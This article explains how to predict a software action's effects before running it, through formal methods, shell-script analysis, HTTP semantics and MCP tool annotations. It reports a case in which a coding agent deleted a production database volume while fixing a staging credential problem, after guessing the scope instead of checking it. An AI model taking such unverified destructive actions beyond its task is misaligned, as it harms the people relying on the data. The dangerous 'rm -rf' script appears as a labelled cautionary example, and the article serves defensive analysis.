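# Predicting what an action will do to a software system before running it

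## What it means to predict an action's effects

Predicting an action's effects on a software system means working out, before running it, what it will change. The action can be as small as one terminal command or as large as deploying a new version of a service that other services call. Programmers do this informally when they read a script before running it, and compilers and deployment tools make narrower predictions automatically. Prediction matters more now that language-model agents, in which a model chooses commands and other software runs them, work on live systems, often without anyone reading each command first.

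An agent often has to predict an action's effects because there is no copy of the system to try it on. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes company systems that hold millions of records under differing privacy and access restrictions, which a company may be unable, or not allowed, to duplicate. Testing a deletion on the live system would change the data for every other process that reads it.

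### A script that nobody should run

The three lines of shell script below clean up after a finished project. They are an example of a dangerous script and are not meant to be run.

```
root=$(readlink -e "$1")
rm -rf "$root"/*
curl -X DELETE "$API/volumes/$VOLUME_ID"
```

Line 1 takes a directory name from the user, follows any symbolic links in it (file system entries that point to other entries) and stores the real, absolute path as `root`. Line 2 is meant to delete the contents of that directory, including subdirectories, without asking for confirmation. Line 3 sends a hosting provider a request to delete a storage volume (a rented virtual disk) that the project no longer needs.

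A good deal of what decides the outcome appears nowhere in the text:

- Whether the directory exists. According to GNU's *readlink(1)*, the manual page for the version common on Linux, `-e` requires every part of the path to exist, and the command suppresses most error messages by default. A failed `readlink`, as GNU's *readlink* describes it, prints nothing and returns a nonzero exit code, which this script never checks. That leaves `root` empty and turns line 2 into `rm -rf /*`, a command against the whole file system. (Tracing each path through the code is the systematic way to find such cases.)
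- Which `readlink` the machine has. OpenBSD's *readlink(1)* lists only the options `-f` and `-n`. NetBSD documents a few more, but no `-e`. Apple added even `-f` only in macOS 12.3, as Scripting OS X (2022) recorded. A program that meets an unknown option ordinarily stops with an error and prints no result, so on OpenBSD or NetBSD a perfectly good directory can also lead to an empty `root`.
- What lies mounted below the directory. Mounting makes another disk, or a folder on another machine, appear as an ordinary subdirectory, and `rm -rf` goes on into it.
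- What else uses the volume. `$VOLUME_ID` holds an identifier, and an identifier does not show whether a live database keeps its files there.

### States, actions and observations

The *state* of a system is everything about it that can affect what happens next: files, databases, settings, running processes and the outside services it depends on. An *action* is one thing an agent can do to the system, such as a command, a code change or an API call (a request to another program's interface). An *observation* is what the agent gets back, which might be a printed line, a record, an error or nothing.

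A *precondition* is something that must be true of the state for an action to have a given effect. For example, line 1 yields a usable path only if the directory exists. An *effect* is a difference between the state before the action and the state after it, intended or not. On a busy system, this comparison also picks up changes that other programs made at the same time, which makes effects harder to measure. A *transition model* is any rule, program or trained predictor that gives the state or output that follows from a given state and action.

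The choice of what to count as state determines what a model can predict. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studies language models that simulate Python programs line by line. The state in these simulations consists of the program's variables and its current place in the code. That is enough for a function that sorts a list. For the clean-up script, the same definition would include the value of `root` but leave out the disk and the hosting provider, which are the only things the script is meant to change.

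With the wider definition, the agent never sees the whole state. Li and colleagues point out that the state of a company workspace may include the contents of millions of documents along with service configurations and system logs, far too much to place in front of a language model. The agent sees a message and has to infer the rest. The standard mathematics for this condition, *partial observation*, is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling et al. (1998) set out for artificial intelligence. It gives the probability of the next observation as a sum:

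P(o | s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | s′, a)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ one possible next state and o one possible observation. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the system ends up in s′ if the agent does a in s. The observation function O(o | s′, a) is the chance that the agent then sees o. Σₛ′ adds up the product of these two chances over every possible next state. Li and colleagues write the same formula as an integral, but their observation depends only on the next state. Keeping the action in O, as Kaelbling et al. do, suits software better, because `pwd` and `ls` leave the system in the same state but print different text.

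The formula starts from a known s, which the agent does not have. Kaelbling et al. replace it with a *belief state* b, a list that gives each possible state s a probability b(s). The prediction becomes an average over that list:

P(o | b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | s′, a)

Once the real observation arrives, the agent revises b by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of states that made the observation likely. The paper's example is a corridor of four squares, made up of a goal and three squares that look identical. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of the lookalikes, and each move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. If the agent tries to move east and then sees a lookalike square instead of the goal, the three probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

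### Rule, state and chance

An agent can fail to predict line 3 because it does not know the rule, which is what the provider's code does with a deletion request. Even if it knows the rule, it may not know the state, which is what the volume contains. Some outcomes cannot be predicted with certainty however much the agent reads. The connection may drop after the provider has deleted the volume but before the reply arrives, or another program may write a new file into the directory between lines 1 and 2.

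The formula represents ignorance of the state as a belief b spread over several states, and open outcomes as a T or an O that gives several results some chance each. Kaelbling et al. explicitly distinguish the two, noting that in the simpler, fully observable version of their framework, an agent can be very uncertain about what its actions will do but is never uncertain about its current state. The formula does not represent ignorance of the rule, because it takes T and O as given, which is a large assumption for software.

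The line between state and chance depends on how much the state includes. If it includes everything that can affect what happens next, then it includes the other program's schedule, and the surprise file resulted from the state rather than from chance. In practice, a fact counts as part of the state if the agent could have obtained it beforehand.

Incidents at Railway, a hosting company, in April 2026 show the first two kinds of ignorance in an action much like line 3. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for the return of a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window in the documentation covered only deletions made in the dashboard, the company's web interface. The effect of deleting a volume therefore depended on which route was used. Railway extended the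 48-hour window to the API in a notice of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), so an agent that had correctly learned the April rule would have mispredicted the effect of the same script in May.

The case that prompted the notice also involved the system's state. Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, a coding agent working in the staging environment (the company's test copy) hit a credential mismatch and deleted a volume to fix it. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. In the explanation he reproduces, which the agent generated at his request, it said it had guessed that the deletion would stay within staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A language model's account of its own past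 behaviour is weak evidence of what produced that behaviour. Even without that account, though, predicting the deletion's effect clearly required knowing which data the volume held. That depended on the state of PocketOS's system that Friday and could not be found in the provider's source code.

It helps to distinguish ignorance of a system's rules, ignorance of its current state, and chance, because each needs a different remedy. An agent can learn the rules from source code and documentation, and the state by querying the live system. When the outcome depends on chance, the agent can only choose actions whose bad outcomes it can tolerate or reverse.

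### What an action leaves alone

Most of the facts a prediction has to cover are ones the action doesn't change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this difficulty, known as the *frame problem*, in 1969, when they tried to write rules for actions in formal logic. In one example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it. They could not prove that the call would go through, because no rule stated that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They had to add that rule. With n actions and m facts, up to m × n such statements may be needed. For 200 commands and 10,000 facts about a server, that is two million statements, nearly all of them trivial.

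The same work describes a related problem with preconditions. A plan to look up someone's number and call them may fail because the page is torn out of the phone book, the entry is wrong, or the telephone system is out of order. One can add a condition to rule out each of these failures, but can then always think of another failure.

An answer to the frame problem came a year later from SRI, a research institute in California that was building a mobile robot. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, describe a planning program in which each action has a name, a precondition and two lists. The delete list names facts that the action may make false, and the add list names facts that it makes true. Everything on neither list carries over:

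new state = (old state − delete list) + add list

The planner in *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) assumes that an action changes only what its description lists. This convention avoids having to prove repeatedly that, for example, a box has not moved while the robot crossed the room, which drastically reduces the search. Much of the planning software that followed kept the convention.

A description of line 3 in this style would have the precondition "the volume exists and the agent has permission to delete it", a delete list containing "the volume exists", and an empty add list. "The production database works" and "last week's backup is available" are on neither list, so the planner carries both over as true. Crane reports that one call made both false, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself.

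Nilsson and Fikes anticipated a version of this problem. They note that a person describing an action may be unable to list every fact it makes false, because some facts follow from others. For example, whether two boxes are side by side follows from where each box is. Their planner therefore stores each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on, and removes the derived fact when any of those is removed. This method would also work for the backups if someone had recorded that they depend on the volume. Without that record, the planner would keep a false statement about the backups in its model.

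In the robot's world, the designers wrote both the rooms and the actions, so an omission was a mistake in a short list they controlled. A software action triggers code that other people wrote. A database may delete linked records when one record is deleted, and a deployment may restart services owned by people who don't know the person deploying. No single list covers all these effects, so assuming that anything unlisted stays unchanged risks missing some of them.

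Assuming instead that anything unlisted may have changed does not help, because the agent would then know almost nothing about the system after its first command. It is more workable to rely on something being unchanged only where a control enforces it. The token (a digital key) that Crane's agent found had been created for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes in any environment. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to one project or one environment. If the token had been limited to staging, the claim that production stays unchanged would have rested on the provider's access check instead of the agent's list.

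### What the agent sees and what changes

The formula gives the probability of an observation, which is a poor guide to an action's effect. Line 2, for example, prints nothing when it succeeds, so a prediction of no output is correct whether the directory held scratch files or a mounted disk with the only copy of the customer records.

Some invented numbers for line 3 show the gap between predicting the reply and predicting the effect on production. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the volume belonging to staging alone and 0.1 to its also holding the production database. The provider always carries out the deletion, and in either case the confirmation reaches the agent 98 times in 100, with a timeout otherwise. The predicted chance of seeing a confirmation is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.98, so the agent can forecast one confidently and almost always be right. The chance that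 production loses its database is still 0.1. Seeing the confirmation doesn't change the agent's probabilities under Bayes' rule, because it was equally likely in both states. A timeout doesn't change them either, though an agent could easily read it as a sign that nothing had happened.

People can also overestimate a loss from what they observe. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that his most recent recoverable backup was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite. Railway later recovered the data.

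Predicting observations still makes sense, partly because the predictions are easy to check. Anyone can compare the predicted text with the actual output, whereas nobody can record the full state of a large system before and after each command. Li and colleagues also need the observation itself because their method explores several hypothetical courses of action in parallel, and an agent cannot choose its second step without a reply to its first. Language models trained to predict what a command will return, which papers often call world models, mostly predict observations rather than full states for similar reasons.

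The difference may persist over time, because an effect that matters will eventually be observed, but perhaps not by the agent. In the PocketOS case, rental companies observed the effect on a Saturday morning, when they had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

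## Working out effects from source code

Source code is the best evidence of a system's rules, since it is what the machine will execute. Reading it for effects means looking for every operation that changes something outside the program's own memory, and for the conditions under which execution gets there. The procedure goes in this order:

1. Find the entry point, the place where execution starts for this action. For a script it is the first line, and for an API call it is the function that handles the request.
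2. Resolve names and configuration. A name such as `readlink` or `$API` stands for something else, and the machine's search path, environment variables and settings files determine what.
3. Follow each call down until it reaches an operation that changes state, such as deleting a file, updating a database, stopping a process or sending a request over the network.
4. Collect the conditions that must hold for execution to reach each of these operations, including whether earlier commands succeeded.
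5. Write one row for each path, with its condition and its effects.

### The clean-up script, path by path

The clean-up script starts at line 1 with a directory name in `$1`. Line 1 only reads, so line 2 is the first operation that changes anything. Neither line contains an `if`, but line 1 still creates a branch because `readlink` can succeed or fail. A shell script continues after a failed command unless it is set to stop (with `set -e`, for example), so this one continues to line 2 even if `readlink` fails.

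Both failures described earlier, a missing directory and a `readlink` without `-e` (such as OpenBSD's), leave `root` empty. According to the GNU manual, `readlink` treats an unavailable part of the path like a missing one, so an offline network folder also leaves `root` empty. An unknown option is a usage error, for which NetBSD documents an exit status of 1. `$(...)` doesn't capture the error message because it goes to standard error rather than standard output.

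Line 2 then becomes `rm -rf /*`. GNU's *Treating / specially* explains that `rm` normally does not operate on any directory that resolves to `/`, as a safeguard against deleting the whole file system. The safeguard does not help here because the shell expands `/*` into a list such as `/bin /etc /home` before `rm` starts, and `/` itself is not on the list.

| Condition | Value of `root` | Effect of line 2 |
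|---|---|---|
| `readlink` accepts `-e`, and `$1` leads to a directory other than `/` | The directory's absolute path | Deletes the directory's contents |
| `readlink` accepts `-e`, and `$1` leads to an ordinary file | The file's absolute path | None, because the pattern matches nothing and `-f` suppresses the error |
| `readlink` accepts `-e`, and `$1` leads to `/` | `/` | Deletes everything under the top directory that the user may delete |
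| `readlink` accepts `-e`, but part of the path is missing or unavailable | Empty | Deletes everything under the top directory that the user may delete |
| `readlink` rejects `-e` or is not installed | Empty | Deletes everything under the top directory that the user may delete, whatever `$1` is |

(The pattern `*` skips names that begin with a dot, so hidden entries at the first level survive in every row.)

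Writing out the rows shows that testing for an empty `root` would not be enough, which is easy to miss when reading the script. If `$1` is a symbolic link to `/`, `root` is not empty and the script still deletes everything. The ordinary case in the first row also requires that no directory worth keeping is mounted inside the one being deleted. GNU's manual for `rm` describes a throwaway build directory with `/home` mounted inside it, where deleting the build directory deletes everyone's home files too. `--one-file-system` makes `rm` skip directories on other file systems, but it doesn't protect `/home` if both directories are on the same file system.

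A *possible effect* occurs on at least one path through the code, and a *certain effect* occurs on every path. Line 2 has no certain effects. Line 3's effect may not be certain either, even though nothing guards it. If an administrator hits one of the bottom three rows, line 2 would probably remove the `curl` program before line 3 could use it, and the storage volume would survive.

### The Steam deletion bug

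A script with the same structure did real damage in January 2015. Steam, Valve's game store, deleted the personal files of some of its Linux users. GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) points to a line in the start-up script, `steam.sh`, under a comment that reads "Scary!". Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, give the core of it:

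```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`$0` holds the name the user started the script with, and `${0%/*}` cuts off the last slash and whatever follows it. For `/opt/steam/steam.sh`, that leaves `/opt/steam`. The script enters this directory and, if that works, prints its full path. But a user who starts the script from inside its own folder may use the bare name `steam.sh`, which has no slash. The script then tries to enter a directory called `steam.sh`, fails and prints nothing. `STEAMROOT` is left empty, so the last line clears the root directory.

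The `rm` line was also inside a function, `reset_steam()`, that ran only when Steam tried to remove and reinstall itself after a failed start. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), a second unset variable seems to have triggered the function. Someone tracing the code would have had to find both conditions, hundreds of lines apart, to predict the deletion.

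The user who first reported the bug had moved his Steam folder. He lost everything his account owned, including the contents of a 3 TB external drive, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive* reports that Valve said a "handful of users" were affected and that it could not reproduce the problem. Ordinary launches set `STEAMROOT` correctly, which may explain both. Tests tend to follow the paths people normally take, so tracing the code is mostly useful for other paths.

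Repairing such a script takes the same care. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) show two repairs that differ by a single character. One runs the deletion only if `realpath "$STEAMROOT/"` differs from `/`, and the other, with `=` in place of `!=`, runs it only if they are equal. The first is safe only where `realpath` is installed, although they describe it as safe in all executions and environments. If `realpath` is missing and `STEAMROOT` is empty, the test compares an empty string with `/`, and the deletion runs because the two differ.

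### Three formal methods

*Symbolic execution* builds the table mechanically. An engine runs the program with symbols in place of unknown inputs and splits in two at each branch. For every path it keeps a *path condition*, which lists what must be true for execution to go that way. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints) then looks for inputs that meet the path condition and also cause harm. Let r be the path that `readlink` prints when it succeeds:

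success: r ≠ "" and root = r, so line 2 targets r + "/\*"

failure: root = "", so line 2 targets "/\*"

The solver checks whether the target can equal "/\*". On the failure path, it always does. On the success path, r + "/\*" = "/\*" would require r = "", which contradicts the path condition, so the solver reports that path as safe. This deduction is valid for strings, but the path is unsafe because r = "/" produces "//\*", a different string that refers to the same files. Symbolic execution can therefore miss an effect when its model of the environment is too simple.

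Symbolic execution also misses effects when it runs out of time. A program with n two-way branches has up to 2ⁿ paths. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues count 83 explicit branching points in the Steam script before the deletion, which allows up to 2⁸³, or about 10²⁵, paths. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (Horváth, Kovács and Porkoláb, 2024) describes checking every path as intractable. The paper covers work on the Clang Static Analyzer, a bug finder for C and related languages, and describes infrastructure that includes automatic suppression of false positives. These arise when the engine has too little information about a value and allows it to be anything.

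*Weakest preconditions*, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975, work backwards from the desired outcome. For a piece of code S and an outcome Q, wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition on the state beforehand that guarantees Q afterwards. For an assignment, one takes Q and puts the assigned expression in place of the variable. For the script, let Q be "everything directly under `/` is still there", and suppose that the user may delete anything and that there are no unusual mounts:

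wp(line 2, Q) = (root ≠ "" and root ≠ "/")

wp(line 1; line 2, Q) = (out ≠ "" and out ≠ "/")

where out is what `readlink -e "$1"` prints. With the manual's help, the last line turns into a checklist: `readlink` accepts `-e`, every part of `$1` exists and is available, and `$1` does not lead to `/`. An agent can test all of this before running anything, which makes the method attractive for prediction.

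If the commands are described correctly, a weakest-precondition calculation does not miss a violation of Q. Loops are difficult because somebody has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on each pass through the loop. If the invariant is too weak, the calculated precondition is stricter than necessary, which causes false alarms about runs that would not have violated Q.

*Abstract interpretation*, from Patrick and Radhia Cousot (1977), replaces exact values with coarse descriptions and merges the descriptions from different paths where the paths meet. Suppose a string can only be described as "empty", "non-empty" or "unknown". After line 1, `root` is non-empty on one path and empty on the other, so the merged description is "unknown". An unknown string followed by `/*` could be just `/*`, so the analysis raises a warning. If the programmer wraps line 2 in a test that `root`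 is not empty, the description of `root` inside the test becomes "non-empty" and the warning goes away.

Merging makes the analysis fast but loses information. If the author instead records the success of `readlink` in a variable `ok` and tests that, the calculation goes as follows:

success: ok = 1, root non-empty

failure: ok = 0, root empty

merged: ok is 0 or 1, root unknown

In the code that runs only if `ok = 1`, `root` cannot be empty. The analysis still warns that it might be, because merging the paths lost the connection between the two variables. Symbolic execution keeps the paths separate, so it would not give this false warning.

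When code can take several paths, its possible effects are the union of the effects on all paths, and its certain effects are their intersection. For paths with the effects {delete project files}, { } and {delete everything}, the union contains both deletions and the intersection is empty. An analysis built never to miss anything will overstate the possible effects and understate the certain ones. Someone worried about damage needs the possible effects, while someone counting on a backup before a deletion needs to know that the backup is certain.

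### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioral property. This result, *Rice's theorem*, applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack.

No algorithm can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will delete `/data`. If a program P leaves `/data` alone, adding a line at the end that deletes `/data` creates a program that deletes it if and only if P finishes. A perfect predictor of deletions could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

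The theorem does not rule out correct answers for particular programs, including three-line scripts. Nor does it rule out a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" or always errs on the side of warning. Strictly, it does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but in practice they have far too many states to list. When an agent is about to run a script, the problem is more often a missing fact, such as which `readlink` the machine has, than undecidability.

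### Calls that the code does not show

In large programs, the procedure fails most often at the step of following calls. A program can use *reflection*, which means inspecting and using its own parts as it runs, to call a function named in a settings file. It can also generate new code and run it, as a shell script does with `eval "$COMMAND"`. It may call a compiled program whose source is unavailable, or a library whose version depends on when somebody last installed it. The effect of `readlink -e`, for example, depends on the installed version.

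Benjamin Livshits and colleagues addressed these gaps in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015). A *sound* analysis accounts for everything a program might do. They knew of no realistic analysis of whole programs that did not deliberately skip some difficult language feature. They proposed calling an analysis *soundy* if it handles most features soundly and skips a known few, and they asked designers to state which features they skip. If a soundy tool finds no deletion in a program, the program could still delete something through a skipped feature.

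A *call graph* records which functions can call which others. In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020), Li Sui and colleagues ran the tests of 31 Java programs, recorded the calls that took place, and checked how many appeared in call graphs computed from the code alone. The median *recall*, the share of actual calls that the graph contained, was 0.884. Recall is lower for Python. Vitalis Salis and colleagues reported a recall of about 70% for their tool *PyCG* (2021), although 99% of the calls it reported were real.

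A single call missing from the call graph is enough to hide a deletion further down the path, so the risk grows with the length of the path. If a deletion lies five calls below the entry point, and each call independently has a 0.884 chance of being in the graph, the probability that the graph contains the whole chain is 0.884⁵, or about 0.54. Independence is a crude assumption, since gaps cluster around a few language features.

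For programs without available source, experiments can replace reading. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) runs a command many times in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what the command does to the file system. It uses a language model only beforehand, to extract the command's options from its manual. Even `rm` needs many runs, because its behaviour depends on both its options and the files. Given a directory, plain `rm` returns an error and deletes nothing, while `rm -r` deletes the directory and its contents. Caruca generates 8,749,056 combinations of options and file-system states for `rm` alone. Of 60 commands that already had correct descriptions, it described 59 correctly.

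Caruca normally tries at most four options at once, which covers almost every use that Lamprou and colleagues found in scripts on GitHub. It does not try different values for environment variables, though these can affect a command's behavior. For example, `POSIXLY_CORRECT` determines whether GNU's `readlink` reports most errors by default.

### Checkers for shell scripts

Shell scripts are especially hard to predict from source code, because nearly every line calls an outside program and the shell rewrites each line before running it. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) defines the standard Unix shell mathematically, in a form that a computer can also execute. The resulting shell, Smoosh, followed the standard more closely than any of seven existing shells on three test suites. It also includes a symbolic stepper, which shows how the shell processes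 a command when some values are unknown. A definition like this can determine what a command expands to, but predicting what a program such as `rm` does with the result requires a separate description of that program.

Checkers for everyday scripts offer weaker guarantees. ABash applied abstract interpretation to Bash, the usual Linux shell, and found bugs in open-source projects. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), ABash does not guarantee soundness or completeness because Bash is so dynamic. The most common tool is ShellCheck, a *linter*, which looks for suspicious patterns in the text without working out what the script would do. It gained a check for the Steam pattern only after the disaster.

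SaSh, a system by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, uses symbolic execution. It combines a model of the shell with hand-written descriptions of what commands require and what they change when they succeed or fail. It explores dangerous-looking branches first and follows most loops for at most three iterations. On 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115, 97 of them within a second. It found the Steam bug in 4.8 seconds. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42 of the 116 bugs. After the researchers rewrote the scripts in equivalent ways, for instance by moving a slash from one line to another, it gave no relevant warning for any of those 42.

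The figure of 115 somewhat overstates SaSh's performance, because its designers chose the eight kinds of misbehaviour it looks for by reviewing the benchmark scripts, so they were testing it partly on familiar material. They also report no false positives, but they checked only whether a warning about a known bug disappeared once the bug was fixed, so it is unclear how many other warnings a user would have to read. Better evidence comes from new code, where SaSh led to 70 bug reports in 44 open-source projects. Maintainers had accepted 27 fixes when the paper was written.

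To avoid a flood of warnings, SaSh assumes that commands succeed and explores failure only where the script explicitly branches on the result. The Steam script has such a branch, the `&&` between `cd` and `echo`, but the clean-up script has none. SaSh would therefore assume that `readlink` succeeds with some unknown path, and would probably report nothing about line 2. ShellCheck is cruder but should catch the problem, so it makes sense to run both. Lazarek and colleagues noted in 2025 that ShellCheck flags `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*`, which has the same form, and suggests `"${STEAMROOT:?}"`, which stops the script if the variable is empty.

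In SaSh, Lazarek and colleagues also make an optimistic assumption about failures, that a failed `rm` changed nothing. Yet an ordinary user who runs `rm -rf /*` gets errors for the system's files and still loses their own. This simplification does little harm in a bug finder, but an agent may need to know what remains after an error.

### Language models as readers of code

Many agents now skip these tools and have a language model read the code. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) tested models on producing call graphs, data-flow graphs (which show where each value comes from and where it goes) and syntax trees. The models generally did poorly, although they were strong at writing, summarising and translating code. Extra training on static analysis improved their results on the simple tasks but not on the harder ones.

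Questions about single dependencies seem to be easier. In *CoRe* (2025), Danning Xie and colleagues asked ten models whether one value or branch in a program depends on another, and whether information can flow between two points. The models identified dependencies well but struggled when the answer took several steps of reasoning. This makes effects harder to predict when a deletion depends on a condition hundreds of lines away, as it did in Steam's script. Models have become much better at programming since 2025, so the size of these weaknesses today is uncertain.

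Newer tests still find weaknesses in how models reason about code. *CoRE* (2026) tests whether a model's answers hold up when the same function is implemented differently, and whether the model can also answer questions about intermediate steps. Eight leading models showed a pronounced lack of robustness, along with what the researchers call superficial execution, meaning that they took shortcuts instead of working through the code. The tests are mostly in Python and build on older public problem sets that may have leaked into training data, which would tend to inflate the models' scores. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) tests models on whole repositories, with questions about loops, program state, data flow and exceptions. Based on the results, the researchers favour combining models with program analysis.

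One sensible way to build the path-and-effect table is to have a parser list the operations, since it can find every literal `rm` and `curl` in a script without skipping a file. The model can then propose the condition under which each operation runs, and a solver or a test can check it. If the model did the listing, it might leave out a row, which is very hard to notice, whereas a reviewer can see and question a wrong condition.

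## Using documentation and declared effects

Line 3 of the clean-up script sends a request to code that the agent cannot read, because the provider runs it on its own machines. Most payment services, mail services and cloud platforms work the same way. Documentation is usually the only evidence of their rules that an agent can get without trying the action. It is also useful when the agent can read the code, because the code shows only what one version does. Maintainers can use a manual to commit to keeping a behaviour or to warn users not to rely on it.

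### From a reference page to a table of effects

An agent can turn a reference page into the same kind of table that tracing produced for line 2. It sorts each sentence into preconditions, effects, scope (which objects the action affects) and reversibility. It then marks each entry as *stated* if the page states it explicitly, *implied* if the agent inferred it from the wording or a general standard, and *absent* if the page doesn't mention it.

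Here is an invented but typical entry for line 3. Its last sentence resembles the recovery window in Railway's documentation in April 2026.

> `DELETE /volumes/{id}` deletes a volume. Requires a token with write access. Returns 204. Customers can restore deleted volumes from the dashboard for 48 hours.

| Field | Entry for line 3 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The token has write access | Stated |
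| Precondition | The volume exists | Implied |
| Precondition | No running service needs the volume | Absent |
| Effect | The provider deletes the volume | Stated |
| Effect | The deletion is complete when the reply arrives | Implied by the code 204 |
| Effect | What happens to the volume's backups | Absent |
| Scope | One volume, the one with this identifier | Implied |
| Scope | Which environments keep data on it | Absent |
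| Reversibility | Customers can restore it for 48 hours | Stated |
| Reversibility | The 48 hours also apply to deletions through the API | Implied |

The entry in the bottom row would have been false at Railway in April. It is a natural reading of the page, so it helps to mark it as an inference. If an entry is missing, the agent should look for the answer in the next step, when it reads the live system. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume said in its own explanation that it had guessed the answer to the question about environments.

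The script can also send a request whose effect the page does not describe. If `$VOLUME_ID` is empty, line 3 sends the provider a delete request for `/volumes/`, the address of the whole collection.

### HTTP's safe and idempotent methods

Some of the implied entries come from HTTP, the protocol that carries most API calls. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard RFC 9110, defines what each request method means. It recommends status code 204 for a deletion the server has carried out and 202 for one it has accepted but not yet carried out, so 204 implies that the deletion is complete.

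An HTTP method is *safe* if the client is not asking for any change to the server's state. GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are safe. The server may still change something on its own, and *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a page in Mozilla's MDN reference for web developers, gives logging as an example. A developer can also break the convention. The HTTP standard warns about addresses such as `page?do=delete`, where a program that just follows links would delete pages.

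A method is *idempotent* if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect on the server as one. MDN's *Idempotent* lists PUT, DELETE and all the safe methods, and notes that a client can retry them when it doubts whether a request arrived. POST and PATCH carry no such guarantee. If f(s) is the state that a request produces from state s, idempotence means:

f(f(s)) = f(s)

A request is idempotent if sending it twice leaves the system in the same state as sending it once. Suppose a customer has volumes A and B. Deleting A leaves only B, and deleting A again still leaves only B, so DELETE is idempotent, even though the second reply will probably be a "not found" error. Idempotence doesn't limit how much the first request changes, so an idempotent request may destroy the only copy of a database. It therefore helps an agent decide whether to repeat a deletion after a timeout, but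 not whether to send it in the first place.

Retrying a delete request can remove the wrong volume. If volume names can be reused, another program may create a new volume named A between the two requests, and the retry then deletes the new one. A developer could also offer `DELETE /volumes/oldest`, which would remove a different volume each time.

Fielding and colleagues define an HTTP DELETE as a request to remove the link between an address and what it leads to. The server may or may not destroy the data or free the storage. A caller therefore cannot assume that data deleted by mistake is recoverable, or that a customer's records are gone after being deleted at the customer's request.

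Many APIs don't use these distinctions. For example, APIs built on the query language GraphQL commonly use POST requests for both reads and deletions, so the method doesn't indicate what effect a request will have.

### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client*, the software around the model, calls them. The model normally sees each tool's name, input format and description, but not its code. Since March 2025 a server has also been able to attach four yes-or-no *annotations*. Model Context Protocol's blog post of March 2026 gives their meanings and default values:

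| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Value for line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy things, not just add them | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, such as websites | true | Depends on what the server's author counts as outside |

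Under MCP, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may modify or destroy data and reach external systems. In *STRIPS*, by contrast, an action changes only what its description lists. MCP's default is better for avoiding damage, though clients vary in how strictly they follow it.

The annotations describe a tool rather than a particular call. A tool that deletes volumes has the same four values whether the volume is empty or holds the production database.

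Annotations also depend on the honesty and care of whoever wrote the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for programmers, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. One answer is for the client to believe an unknown server's warning that a tool is destructive, since it loses little by doing so, but not to skip a confirmation because the server claims that the tool is read-only.

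The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026 and was still the latest in September, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations, but another change makes idempotence more important. If the connection breaks while a server is replying, the client can no longer resume the reply and must resend the request under a new identifier, even though the server may already have carried out the first one.

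*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice, receives no confirmation and pays it again. The `idempotentHint` annotation can indicate that repeating a call is harmless, but it does not supply an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request. No annotation specifies how to check whether the first payment went through or how to reverse it.

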